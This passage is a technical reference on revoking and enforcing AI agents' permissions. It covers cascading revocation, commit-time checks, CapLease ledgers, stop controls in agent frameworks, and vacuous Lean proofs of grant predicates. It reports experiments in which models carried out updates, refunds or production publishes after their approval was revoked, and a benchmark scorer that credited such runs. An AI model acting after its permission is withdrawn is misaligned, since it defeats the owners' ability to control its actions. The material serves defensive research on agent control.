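Suppose Dana revokes the supervisor's permission at 14:10, after the supervisor has delegated part of it to a worker. In AgentCap, the worker's next call fails because the gateway checks revocation at every step of the chain. DelegateGuard marks the supervisor's capability and all its descendants as revoked. Revoking delegated permissions matters when a worker's job is queued, since the worker may start after Dana has cancelled the task.

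With macaroons, the service can discard *K*, which invalidates the original and everything derived from it. To cut off only the worker and its helpers, the supervisor must have planned ahead, for instance by adding a caveat that requires fresh confirmation from a revocation service.

Cutting off the children is the safer choice if an attacker has taken over the supervisor, because the attacker may have created some of them. But Dana may only be replacing the supervisor and want its workers to finish. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, makes this choice explicit. Each signed permission, called a receipt, must specify one of two modes:

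- **Direct:** revocation stops the supervisor from acting or delegating again, but existing children keep their permissions.
- **Cascade:** revocation also stops every descendant from starting a new action or delegating.

A receipt that names neither mode is invalid. Under direct mode, a compromised supervisor could delegate all its permissions just before Dana revokes them. Its children would keep those permissions until they expired or somebody revoked them for each child.

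Schrock's proposal is an individual internet draft, last revised on 9 September 2026, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

### Dividing a budget between children

The receipts draft also prevents the multiplication that AgentCap's delegation rule leaves open. A parent pays for each child out of its own balance, which a shared database calculates as:

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

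If the supervisor has 50 euros and gives 20 to each of two workers, it has 10 left and cannot give 20 to a third. The money leaves the supervisor's balance at once, whether or not the workers spend it. If the system crashes after charging the supervisor but before registering the worker, the amount stays charged until somebody resolves the discrepancy.

This works only if every program that can spend the money uses the same database. With two separate copies, each could allow the full 50 euros. Schrock's own team demonstrated this failure with two databases and also tested the prototype with several children competing for one balance. Nobody has built an independent version.

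### A revocation that arrives during a request

A refund takes several steps, and Dana may revoke permission between them. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) defines the moment after which revocation comes too late. The user first signs a root approval for specific actions. AID-Guard guarantees that every action it carries out descends from a root approval that is still active at that moment. For an outside payment service, the moment comes when AID-Guard records the request in its database as submitted, just before sending it.

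If Dana revokes the root at 14:10:00 and AID-Guard tries to record the request at 14:10:01, AID-Guard refuses the request. If it recorded the request at 14:09:59, the refund may still go through, because the revocation blocks later requests but doesn't cancel one already recorded. The guarantee holds only if every route to the payment service passes through AID-Guard.

The payment service's reply may also get lost. AID-Guard then keeps counting the request against the permission and doesn't allow a replacement request until the service confirms that the first had no effect and can have none later. Otherwise, both requests might result in payments.

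Schrock's draft sets a similar boundary. The database reserves the amount, then checks revocation a second time immediately before the request goes to the payment service. The current prototype skips this second check, so if it reserved the refund at 14:09 and sent it at 14:11, Dana's revocation at 14:10 would not stop it.

Tong and colleagues support their ordering with a proof sketch and a search of a small model that has 199 reachable states and includes revocation-like events. They also ran a prototype with made-up credentials on one computer. It passed 13 tests, each of which changed one element, such as the session or the endpoint, and none of which caused an unauthorised action. In 210 trials with Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money, every outcome matched the prediction.

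AID-Guard was tested on AgentDojo with 44 attack sequences submitted directly, as though an attacker fully controlled the agent. All 44 caused harm without protection. AID-Guard blocked them all and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests.

Agents completed far fewer harmless tasks with AID-Guard than without protection. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 41 of 48 tasks to 20, and Qwen3 Max from 42 to 25. Most of the additional failures came from calls whose arguments differed from the approved ones, even though Tong and colleagues had taken the approvals from the benchmark's reference solutions. In a later run, looser approvals that could be used three times recovered some of the lost completions. The median request took 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 without AID-Guard, mostly because the prototype rechecks permission and writes to its database at each stage.

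## Commit-time authorisation and CapLease: revocation and reuse before the action takes effect

An agent's action can take effect minutes after the check that allowed it. Suppose Dana's grant for order 1042 now runs until 16:00, and agent A requests a refund of 30 euros:

| Time | Event | Is the refund authorised at this time? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:58 | The enforcement point checks the request and approves it | Yes |
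| 14:59 | Dana revokes the grant | No |
| 15:01 | The payment service commits the refund, which makes it final | No |

A check at 14:58 correctly finds that Dana's grant is active, but by 15:01 the grant has been revoked. If the payment service then relies on the earlier check, it pays without permission. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Verifying that order 1042 is unchanged wouldn't help, because the revocation changed Dana's grant, not the order.

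Even if Dana never revokes the grant, the payment service's reply can get lost. Agent A may then request the refund again and obtain two payments from one approval.

### One complete justification at the moment of commit

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, addresses the gap between check and effect with a rule called commit-time authorisation. When a service commits an action, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that action. A justification has up to five parts, each of which can lapse after an earlier check:

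| Part | In the refund example | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Dana permits 30 euros on order 1042 | Dana revokes it, or it expires |
| Premise | The order is still at version 7, which Dana saw | Somebody edits the order |
| Dependency | The fraud check has finished | Somebody reopens the fraud check |
| Binding | The request has the approved order, amount and operation | Another program changes the amount |
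| Eligibility | The task that proposed the refund is still running | Somebody cancels the task |

The grant and the binding are compulsory, and the policy for each kind of action determines which other parts it needs. For an action *c*, the current state *σ* and a set *C* of justifications, the rule is:

CTA(*σ*, *c*, *C*) ⇔ ∃ *J* ∈ *C*: complete(*J*) ∧ trusted(*J*) ∧ coherent(*J*) ∧ live(*J*, *c*) ∧ current(*J*) ∧ ready(*J*) ∧ bound(*J*, *c*) ∧ eligible(*J*)

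The last five conditions match the rows of the table. "Trusted" means that each claim comes from a service entitled to make it, and "coherent" means that every claim names the same justification.

Coherence matters when there are several approvals. Suppose Dana approves the refund at version 7 of the order. The customer edits the order, creating version 8, and a colleague approves the refund for that version but then withdraws the approval. Dana's grant is still live, and the colleague's claim that the order is at version 8 is still true. A program that checks each part separately could combine the two and pay, although no live approval covers version 8. The coherence condition prevents this because Dana's grant and the colleague's version claim name different justifications.

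Under the same rule, if Dana and a colleague both approve version 8 and Dana later withdraws approval, the agent can still act because the colleague's justification is enough.

These errors occur in released products. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen advisories for fixed security flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the approval never covered what the product executed, for example because the approval dialogue hid some of a command's arguments. In five, something changed after the approval. For instance, OpenClaw could run a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved the command to run it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection gives no estimate of how often such failures happen.

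### Checking and paying in one step

A check at 15:01 can still miss a revocation if the service checks the grant and pays the refund in separate steps, because Dana may revoke the grant between them. The service has to do both in one atomic operation, which no other change can interrupt. If one database holds both the grant and the refund, the service can lock the grant, check it, record the refund and release the lock. A revocation then takes effect either before the operation, and prevents the refund, or after the refund is recorded.

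In Santos-Grueiro's system, a monitor called CommitGate collects signed claims and selects a complete justification. The sink, the component that makes the change permanent, then checks authority again as part of the write. A sink that performs every check itself is just as safe without CommitGate. CommitGate mainly adds early refusals, reports of missing evidence and selection code that several services can share.

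If different services handle Dana's approval and the payment, one lock is not enough, so the approval service issues a reservation. The reservation specifies the exact action, the order's version, an expiry time and a number that the payment service accepts only once. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same operation that records the payment.

This limits how long the payment service can act on old information, but it doesn't make revocation immediate. Suppose the approval service issues a ten-second reservation at 14:58:55 and Dana revokes the grant at 14:59:00. The payment service can still pay until 14:59:05, because it doesn't contact the approval service again, but it would refuse to pay at 15:01. Santos-Grueiro proves that if the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each clock is within *ε* of a common time, the payment must happen within *τ* + 2*ε* of issue. Immediate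 revocation would require a way to cancel reservations or a commit that both services coordinate.

A shorter reservation reduces this delay but may expire before the work finishes. With the services on two cloud machines and sixteen client processes changing different tickets, 96.75% of operations finished when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds, at least 99.69% finished in every repetition. When all sixteen tried to change the same ticket, only one in each burst succeeded, because its write advanced the version named in the other fifteen reservations, which a longer lifetime cannot prevent.

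### What agents did after losing permission

In one experiment, an approval service and a ticket service ran separately, and five models each prepared the same kind of ticket update. Santos-Grueiro revoked the approval at different points and ran every combination 15 times, with identical outcomes each time:

| Protection | Approval revoked before the last check | Approval revoked after a successful check |
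|---|---|---|
| None | Updated | Updated |
| Check of the ticket's version | Updated | Updated |
| Fresh check of both services, separate from the write | Refused | Updated |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

The third row shows that checking later is enough only if the check and the write are atomic. In the last row, every revocation came before the approval service had issued the reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during a reservation's lifetime only in a simulation with artificial clock ticks. In that simulation, the action still went through after revocation until the reservation expired.

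A larger study examined whether models stop by themselves. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per condition, the owner withdrew permission or changed a relevant fact partway through. The models received no signal, a notice with the result of their preparation, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised action when nothing blocked it:

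| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. A notice clearly helped, but most models rarely used the status tool. Even a model that obeys every notice cannot react to a revocation that arrives after its last turn. In LangChain's approval process, the model has no turn between the human's decision and the action. In 23 runs where the facts changed during that interval, LangChain carried out all 28 writes that lacked valid permission, and CommitGate's adapter refused all 28 in matching runs.

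Ordinary success scores can miss unauthorised changes. In 13 runs on three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, models made such changes after a late revocation. The official scorer gave all 13 runs full credit because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

Agents can sometimes continue their work after an action is refused. In another test, agents fixed bugs in a Python library and published the result. After their production access was silently revoked, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs without a grant check and in none of the 12 runs with a check. In 11 of the 12 runs with a check, they then followed their instructions and published to a test environment, for which they had a separate grant.

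The zeros for the protected systems mainly show that they were implemented correctly, because the sink and the scoring program applied the same rule. The results for the unprotected systems are more informative, though the tasks are synthetic and Santos-Grueiro introduced the changes deliberately.

### The Lean model and its assumptions

Santos-Grueiro wrote the rule in Lean 4, a programming language with a proof checker, and proved 139 theorems. One shows that after any sequence of revocations, edits and commits, every committed action had a valid justification when it was committed, provided that every write goes through the sink and each commit is atomic.

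Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, meaning the statements Lean accepts without proof. The audit found only `propext`, a standard axiom under which two statements that imply each other are equal. So no theorem depends on an unfinished proof or on a special axiom added to assume that the system is safe.

The audit doesn't remove the conditions written into the theorems themselves. A theorem of the form "if the issuers are honest, then every accepted action has a live grant for the current version" can pass the audit even if the real issuers are dishonest. Santos-Grueiro states three such conditions:

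- **Honest issuers:** each justification names the version of the resource for which somebody actually gave the approval.
- **Unique identifiers:** two justifications never have the same identifier.
- **Origin of claims:** every claim comes from the service that supposedly issued it. This stands in for the assumption that nobody can forge a signature.

In the earlier example with two approvals, reusing an identifier would defeat the coherence condition. The program could then combine Dana's grant with her colleague's version number, and the rule would accept the result.

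According to the paper, neither of its cross-service prototypes meets this theorem's honest-issuer condition as formalised in Lean. In the ticket experiment, for example, the justification names the version the agent observed, and the test setup ensured this was the approved version. The Lean proof also doesn't cover the Python services, crash recovery or policy changes.

Twenty of the 139 theorems are counterexamples that mark the limits of a check or an assumption. One shows that a policy missing a necessary condition can permit a forbidden action even at an atomic sink. Lean also proves that the rule refuses the ticket update once its only approval has lapsed. This rejection lemma shows that the rule does not accept everything.

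### Why a single-use token can pay twice

Commit-time authorisation doesn't by itself limit how often a grant can be used. If Dana's grant stays live and its justification doesn't depend on a version that the first refund changes, a second refund also passes the check. Santos-Grueiro leaves it to the application to require single-use grants.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how one approval can produce two payments even when each token works only once. A user approves one transfer of 500 dollars. The issuer creates token *z*₁ and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent tries again, and the issuer, which records only that *z*₁ has been used, creates *z*₂. The bank has never seen *z*₂, so it makes a second transfer. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

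Their system, CapLease, counts uses of the approval. It identifies an approval by three things:

*α* = (*σ*, *e*, *b*)

Here *σ* is the exact action, including the user, the operation, all its arguments and the resource. *e* identifies the user's confirmation, and *b* is the number of permitted uses. A database called the ledger keeps at most one record for each pair (*σ*, *e*). If the agent requests a new token for the same refund, the ledger returns the existing record with whatever uses remain. A request from another agent or a new session doesn't create a new record either. If Dana wants a second refund of the same amount, she has to confirm it separately.

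Each use goes through three states, starting as "issued". Just before the request goes out, the ledger marks the use as "prepared" and assigns it a key computed from the record, the use number and the tool. If two workers try to prepare the same use at once, only one succeeds. The payment service returns a receipt with the key, and the ledger then marks the use as "committed".

If the system crashes in the "prepared" state, nobody on the agent's side knows whether the payment went through. CapLease resends the request with the same key. A payment service that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of paying again, a property called idempotency. If the service ignores the key, CapLease still limits how many uses it admits but can't prevent a duplicate payment after a crash.

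Revocation works only while the use is in the "issued" state. In the opening timeline, if CapLease prepared the refund at 14:58 and then crashed, Dana's revocation at 14:59 would come too late, and the retry at 15:01 could still pay the refund. AID-Guard sets a similar boundary. A payment service could prevent this late refund by combining the key with a commit-time check. It would return the old result if it had already paid, and otherwise refuse because the grant is no longer live.

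### CapLease's results

Xu and colleagues tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, and the agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after delegation or a restart. These rates apply only when something has already gone wrong.

A baseline that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated proposals. CapLease blocked the duplicates and still allowed the first action. An equally strict server ledger, which keeps the permission on the server and gives the agent only a reference to it, did the same, so the protection comes from the lasting record rather than the token's format. Four existing systems for limiting agents' permissions, including SUDP, which issues single-use grants, allowed a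 repeat under a new token in all 282 test workflows.

The researchers also stopped and restarted programs in 12,000 test schedules. They found no duplicate effects when the receiving service was idempotent. The three database steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

CapLease has to detect when two differently written calls would do the same thing. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs it missed from 13.9% to 0.9% in a test of 324, and none of the 324 pairs with different effects were treated as equivalent. CapLease also relies on the descriptions of its tools. When Xu and colleagues marked tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security cases led to unsafe execution.

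### Whether Stop stops the action

Dana could also try to prevent the refund by rejecting it in an approval prompt or cancelling the agent's run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source agent frameworks. The tests used fixed programs without a language model and recorded whether an action still happened when the control should have prevented it.

| Framework | Another action runs during an approval pause | Action happens after cancellation | Action happens despite a timeout |
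|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approval failure occurs when a framework runs several branches at once. One branch pauses for Dana's decision while another pays the refund, so the money has already gone when she rejects it. In the five Python frameworks, the cancellation failure involved a tool running on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. In LangGraph.js, it also affected ordinary asynchronous code. The OpenAI toolkit avoids one timeout failure by not allowing a time limit on a tool that it cannot cancel.

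Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks likely to trigger the approval failure. An action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. Whenever a model proposed the risky combination of calls in one turn, the action went ahead. On τ-bench tasks, models mostly made changes one at a time, so the flaw may rarely appear in everyday use. The flaw is more likely to appear when a task has two independent actions, such as refunding a customer and sending a message.

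Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is an enforcement point outside the framework that must permit each action before it can reach the outside service. It holds actions that await approval and refuses late actions from cancelled runs. No actions leaked through it in any of the 1,200 runs. SoundGate works only for actions that go through it, and it can't recall an action it has already released.

Later documentation shows similar limits. According to *Airlock* (2026), most frameworks can only request that running work stop, and killing a process is the only forced stop. Under MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that partial work is lost when a process is killed.

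*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes an agent that puts a job in another company's queue before it stops. A remote worker can still carry out the job after the agent's process has exited and its token has stopped working. In the paper's small tests, cancellation alone let such a late action through both times. Ending the permission at its source also failed when the service that performed the action had no check of its own, but adding that check stopped the late action. The proposed protocol reports that a permission can have no further effects only when every registered service has supplied evidence. If one doesn't reply, the result is "indeterminate", however long the controller waits.

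### Revocation during a network failure

If the payment service loses contact with the service that records revocations, it has to refuse requests or rely on what it last knew.

SoundGate refuses irreversible actions while its gate is unreachable. Khan argues that they should wait because otherwise any outage would bypass the control. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes an enforcement system for agents that also blocks every action once the system has been out of contact for a set period. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who can keep the network down can halt every agent in the affected area. Backup connections reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

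The alternative is to store a recent decision and reuse it for a limited time. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) explains that this restores service but creates a period in which a revocation has no effect. The operator chooses how long that period lasts.

Microsoft uses both approaches in Entra, its system for signing in to workplace software. In normal operation, it can revoke sessions within minutes instead of waiting up to an hour for a token to expire, according to Virtualization Review's *Resilient identity foundation* (2026). During an outage, a backup service can issue new tokens for existing sessions if the user met all the required controls, such as a second login factor, when the session began, according to Microsoft's *Resilience defaults*. Administrators can turn this off for sensitive policies, but Microsoft's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup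 authentication service* warns that an outage may then lock users out.

For Dana's refund, suppose the connection fails at 14:58:30, just before she revokes the grant. A payment service that stores decisions for one minute refuses the refund at 15:01, while one that stores them for five minutes pays it. The shorter period suits refunds because a customer can usually wait for the connection to return, but the shop may not recover money it has already paid. An agent that only looks up delivery dates could reasonably use the longer period.

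## A small proof whose grant predicate is always true

A proof checker will accept a proof that "every executed action was granted" even if every possible request counts as granted. Such a grant predicate is trivially satisfiable, so meeting it carries no information. The ten lines of Lean 4 below show how this can happen. They were written for this reference and do not come from a published system.

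```lean
structure Request where
  (caller order amount time : Nat)
structure Capability where
  (holder order ceiling expiry : Nat)
def covers (c : Capability) (r : Request) : Prop :=
  c.holder = r.caller ∧ c.order = r.order ∧ r.amount ≤ c.ceiling ∧ r.time < c.expiry
def executed (granted submitted : Request → Prop) (r : Request) : Prop :=
  submitted r ∧ granted r
theorem executed_was_granted (granted submitted : Request → Prop) (r : Request)
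    (h : executed granted submitted r) : granted r := h.2
```

The first two lines define a request as four whole numbers: the caller, the order, the amount in euros and the time in minutes after midnight. Agent A is 1 and agent B is 2, so agent A's request for 30 euros on order 1042 at 14:20 is `⟨1, 1042, 30, 860⟩`. The next two lines define a capability in the same way, with a holder, an order, a ceiling and an expiry. Dana's grant is `⟨1, 1042, 50, 900⟩`.

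`covers` uses ∧ ("and") to join the four conditions for a capability to cover a request. The holder must be the caller, the orders must match, the amount must not exceed the ceiling, and the request must come before the expiry. `Prop` is Lean's type for statements, which may be true or false.

`executed` describes the gate. A request runs if somebody submits it and it meets the condition `granted`. `granted` has type `Request → Prop`, so it can be any condition on requests, and the model does not yet specify which one.

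The theorem assumes, as `h`, that the gate executed the request `r`. By the definition of `executed`, `h` contains both the fact that somebody submitted `r` and the fact that `r` satisfies `granted`. The expression `h.2` takes the second fact, which completes the proof.

The proof works for any condition in place of `granted`, so the theorem can't distinguish a strict predicate from an empty one.

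### "Granted" defined as true

The simplest empty predicate ignores the request:

```lean
def grantedAlways (_ : Request) : Prop := True
```

With this definition, the gate executes whatever anyone submits, and `executed_was_granted` still holds. A developer might write it as a placeholder while working on the gate and forget to replace it. A condition such as `0 ≤ r.amount` is harder to spot because it looks like a check on the amount, but every natural number satisfies it.

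### A capability that anyone can construct

The next definition looks more sensible, because it mentions capabilities and uses the full list of conditions:

```lean
def grantedIfCoverable (r : Request) : Prop := ∃ c : Capability, covers c r
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The definition requires a capability that covers the request, but doesn't require anyone to have issued it. In this model, a capability is just four numbers, so one exists for every request:

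```lean
theorem every_request_coverable (r : Request) : grantedIfCoverable r :=
  ⟨⟨r.caller, r.order, r.amount, r.time + 1⟩,
    rfl, rfl, Nat.le_refl _, Nat.lt_add_one _⟩
```

You can prove that something exists by giving an example, called a witness, and showing that it meets the conditions. The inner brackets contain the witness. Its holder, order and ceiling are copied from the request, and it expires one minute after the request. The four remaining terms prove the four conditions in `covers`. The first `rfl` proves that the holder equals the caller, and the second proves that the orders are equal. `Nat.le_refl` proves that a number is at most itself, and `Nat.lt_add_one` proves that it is less than itself plus one.

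Suppose agent B requests 5,000 euros on order 7 at 23:00. The witness is `⟨2, 7, 5000, 1381⟩`, and the request counts as granted although Dana has never heard of it. A real capability is useful because only an authorised issuer can create it, but the model omits that property. The published Mashin governance proofs have a predicate with a similar weakness.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

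A theorem can also be empty when its grant predicate is sound. In the version below, `record` is the issuer's list of capabilities and `now` is the current time:

```lean
theorem granted_by_contradiction (record : List Capability) (now : Nat)
    (live : ∀ c ∈ record, now < c.expiry)
    (kept : ∃ c ∈ record, c.expiry ≤ now)
    (granted executed : Request → Prop) (r : Request)
    (h : executed r) : granted r := by
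  obtain ⟨c, hc, old⟩ := kept
  exact absurd (live c hc) (Nat.not_lt.mpr old)
```

The assumption `live` is that no capability in the record has expired. The assumption `kept` is that at least one has, perhaps because the shop keeps old grants for its accounts. Two programmers could each make one of these assumptions for good reasons, but no record satisfies both.

The `obtain` line takes an expired capability `c` from `kept`. By `live`, the same capability has not expired. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so `absurd` can conclude `granted r`. The proof never uses `h`, so it would also work for a gate that refuses nothing.

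Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a real theorem with this fault while translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The source lists the zeros of a function in order of their distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumed that each zero had a larger real part, or horizontal position, than the one before. Some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to zero, so they cannot all be listed in that order. The proof compiled, and all six of the other checking methods in the comparison accepted the translation.

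A review of the proof revealed the contradiction, which led Mei and Douglas to add an automatic test for such faults. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and runs the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion. This test would catch `granted_by_contradiction` but miss `grantedIfCoverable`, because the proof that builds the witness doesn't fit any other conclusion. Their vacuity checks, which also look for theorems with trivial proofs, raised 39 alarms on three outside datasets, and 21 of those alarms were false.

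### Requiring the capability to be in the issuer's record

The repaired predicate accepts only capabilities that the issuer has recorded and nobody has revoked:

```lean
def onRecord (record revoked : List Capability) (r : Request) : Prop :=
  ∃ c ∈ record, c ∉ revoked ∧ covers c r
```

The list `revoked` contains the grants that someone has withdrawn by the time of the request.

The old proof now fails just after the witness, where Lean requires a proof that the witness is in `record`. The old proof has `rfl` there, which proves only that something equals itself. For agent B's request, the new proof would have to show that `⟨2, 7, 5000, 1381⟩` is in the issuer's list. No proof can show this for every list, because the statement is false when the list is empty.

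In this model, a fixed record can never cover every request. The record is a finite list and each capability names one order, so some order has no capability. The predicate would become empty again if its author wrote "there is a record that contains a capability covering the request", because a list containing only a capability built for the request would always satisfy it. The record therefore has to be a fixed input from the issuer, and an attacker must not be able to add to it.

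### A predicate that no request meets

If the service starts before its record has loaded, `record` is the empty list and no request meets `onRecord`. The gate then executes nothing, which makes "every executed action was granted" vacuously true. The shop's customers would soon notice this failure, which a reader of the proof would miss.

When a rule that forbids requests matches nothing, it has the opposite effect and blocks nothing. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines 113 such rules, which people had translated from written policies. A rule passed the soundness check if it covered no request that the policy allows, and twelve passed only because they covered no request at all. One of the twelve was a restriction on registered private receivers of documents, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. The paper proposes requiring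 each rule to cover at least one request.

### What the usual checks establish

Lean has several ways to check a finished proof, which the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists from the quickest to the strictest:

- A double blue tick in the editor shows that Lean's kernel, its core proof checker, has accepted the proof.
- The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind the proof, and reports `sorryAx` if there is a gap in it or in any theorem it uses.
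- The program `lean4checker` runs the stored proofs through the kernel again.
- The program `comparator` builds an untrusted proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves a statement which the reader wrote separately.

`every_request_coverable` passes these checks because its proof is correct. The manual advises readers who are unsure what a theorem means to examine its statement and every definition it refers to.

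The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that axioms that contradict each other undermine proofs, so Lean tracks them. But `#print axioms` does not report `live` and `kept`, because they are assumptions of the theorem itself, like the conditions in Santos-Grueiro's theorems. Lean normally warns that `h` is unused, which is a useful hint here, but a longer proof could use every assumption and still rest on a contradiction.

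Proving more theorems about the same predicate doesn't help. With `grantedIfCoverable`, a developer could use the witness to prove that every delegated refund was granted, that every refund above 1,000 euros was granted, and so on without limit.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for a sorting program that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the original items. The paper's benchmark includes 182 pairs in which a formal contract in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, doesn't match its English requirement. All 182 pass verification, but the benchmark's designers required this, so the number doesn't indicate how common such mistakes are.

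Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for mistakes in existing collections of Lean problems. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, their programs found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, such as false theorems and impossible assumptions. This isn't an error rate, because half of the faults were problem files that used axioms, and the versions overlap. They also describe how the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of Erdős Problem 124 because the formal version was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference before then.

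An unexpectedly easy proof can therefore be a warning, but not a reliable one, because the proof of `executed_was_granted` takes one step whether the predicate is good or bad. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) gives a similar caution about its much larger formalisation. It calls vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation cannot exclude, and describes its evidence against vacuity as indirect.

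### Vacuity detection in model checking

A model checker explores the states that a model of a system can reach and tests whether a property holds. If the property fails, it gives a counterexample. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) notes that most model checkers give no explanation when the property holds, although the model or the property may still contain an error.

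Beer and colleagues devised an efficient way to detect properties that hold for an empty reason. According to Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, it worked for a restricted set of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi extended the approach to more expressive ones. In this line of work, a property *φ* holds vacuously in a system *S* if it has a part *ψ* that makes no difference, so that one could replace *ψ* with any other formula *ξ* and the property would still hold:

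vacuous(*S*, *φ*) ⇔ *S* ⊨ *φ* and, for some part *ψ* of *φ* and every formula *ξ*, *S* ⊨ *φ*[*ψ* ← *ξ*]

Here *S* ⊨ *φ* means that *φ* holds in *S*, and *φ*[*ψ* ← *ξ*] is *φ* with *ψ* replaced by *ξ*.

The property "an acknowledgement follows every request" holds in a system where nobody can send a request, but so does "a fire follows every request". The acknowledgement makes no difference, so the property holds vacuously. Beer and colleagues also generated "interesting witnesses", which show a property holding non-vacuously. Here, that would be a run in which somebody sends a request and an acknowledgement follows.

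The refund theorem has the same form: "if the gate executes a request, the request is granted". Two of the faults above are vacuous in this sense, but in different parts of the sentence:

- With `grantedAlways`, the first part makes no difference. One could replace "the gate executes a request" with "an attacker invents a request", and the statement would still hold.
- With an empty record, the second part makes no difference. The gate executes nothing, so one could replace "granted" in the statement with "fraudulent" and leave the gate unchanged.

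The fault in `grantedAlways` is in its definition and doesn't depend on what the gate does. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies this kind of fault by examining properties independently of any particular system. The fault with the empty record, by contrast, disappears once the record loads.

Not every vacuous result needs a repair. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) cites earlier studies in which the people verifying a system did not consider every detected case a problem. For example, "the gate refuses every request under a revoked grant" holds vacuously in a shop where nobody has revoked a grant yet.

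Vacuity detection also can't find a condition that the author left out, because it only replaces parts of a property that are present. This limit matters more for authorisation. If `covers` had no expiry condition, the predicate would still refuse agent B and both halves of the theorem would make a difference, but agent A could collect its refund at 15:10.

### Four rejection lemmas and an acceptance lemma

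To find a missing condition, one can test each part of the predicate separately. A rejection lemma proves that a particular bad request fails the predicate, and an acceptance lemma proves that a particular good request meets it. For identity, scope, expiry and revocation, the bad case should differ from the good one only in the part under test. For Dana's grant, the five lemmas are:

```lean
def dana : Capability := ⟨1, 1042, 50, 900⟩

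theorem accepts : onRecord [dana] [] ⟨1, 1042, 30, 860⟩ := by
  simp [onRecord, covers, dana]
theorem rejects_identity : ¬ onRecord [dana] [] ⟨2, 1042, 30, 860⟩ := by
  simp [onRecord, covers, dana]
theorem rejects_scope : ¬ onRecord [dana] [] ⟨1, 1042, 80, 860⟩ := by
  simp [onRecord, covers, dana]
theorem rejects_expiry : ¬ onRecord [dana] [] ⟨1, 1042, 30, 910⟩ := by
  simp [onRecord, covers, dana]
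theorem rejects_revocation : ¬ onRecord [dana] [dana] ⟨1, 1042, 30, 860⟩ := by
  simp [onRecord, covers, dana]
```

The symbol ¬ means "not", and `simp` expands the definitions in brackets and simplifies the result. The first lemma shows that agent A's request for 30 euros at 14:20 is accepted. Each of the next three changes only the caller, the amount or the time. In the last, the request is the same as in the first, but Dana's grant is also in the list of revoked grants.

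Each bad request should change only one thing. A single request from agent B for 80 euros at 15:10 would break three conditions, and a predicate that omitted any two of them would still refuse it.

The table shows which lemmas are true for each predicate:

| Predicate | Identity | Scope | Expiry | Revocation | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grantedAlways` | False | False | False | False | True |
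| `grantedIfCoverable` | False | False | False | False | True |
| `onRecord` with an empty record | True | True | True | True | False |
| `onRecord` without the expiry condition | True | True | False | True | True |
| `onRecord` as written | True | True | True | True | True |

The acceptance lemma is easy to forget because it seems unrelated to security. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists five requirements for a function that authorises agents' tool calls. The function must give the same answer to the same input, always return a decision, and refuse if the agent's credentials are invalid, expired or suspended. No call may run without the function's approval, and every decision must leave a signed log entry. The third requirement resembles a set of rejection lemmas, but a function that refused everything would meet all five.

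These lemmas test the predicate, so they don't reveal contradictory assumptions in a theorem about it. To rule those out, the author should give one concrete example that meets all the assumptions and in which the gate executes a refund. No such example exists for `granted_by_contradiction`.

### What the five lemmas leave open

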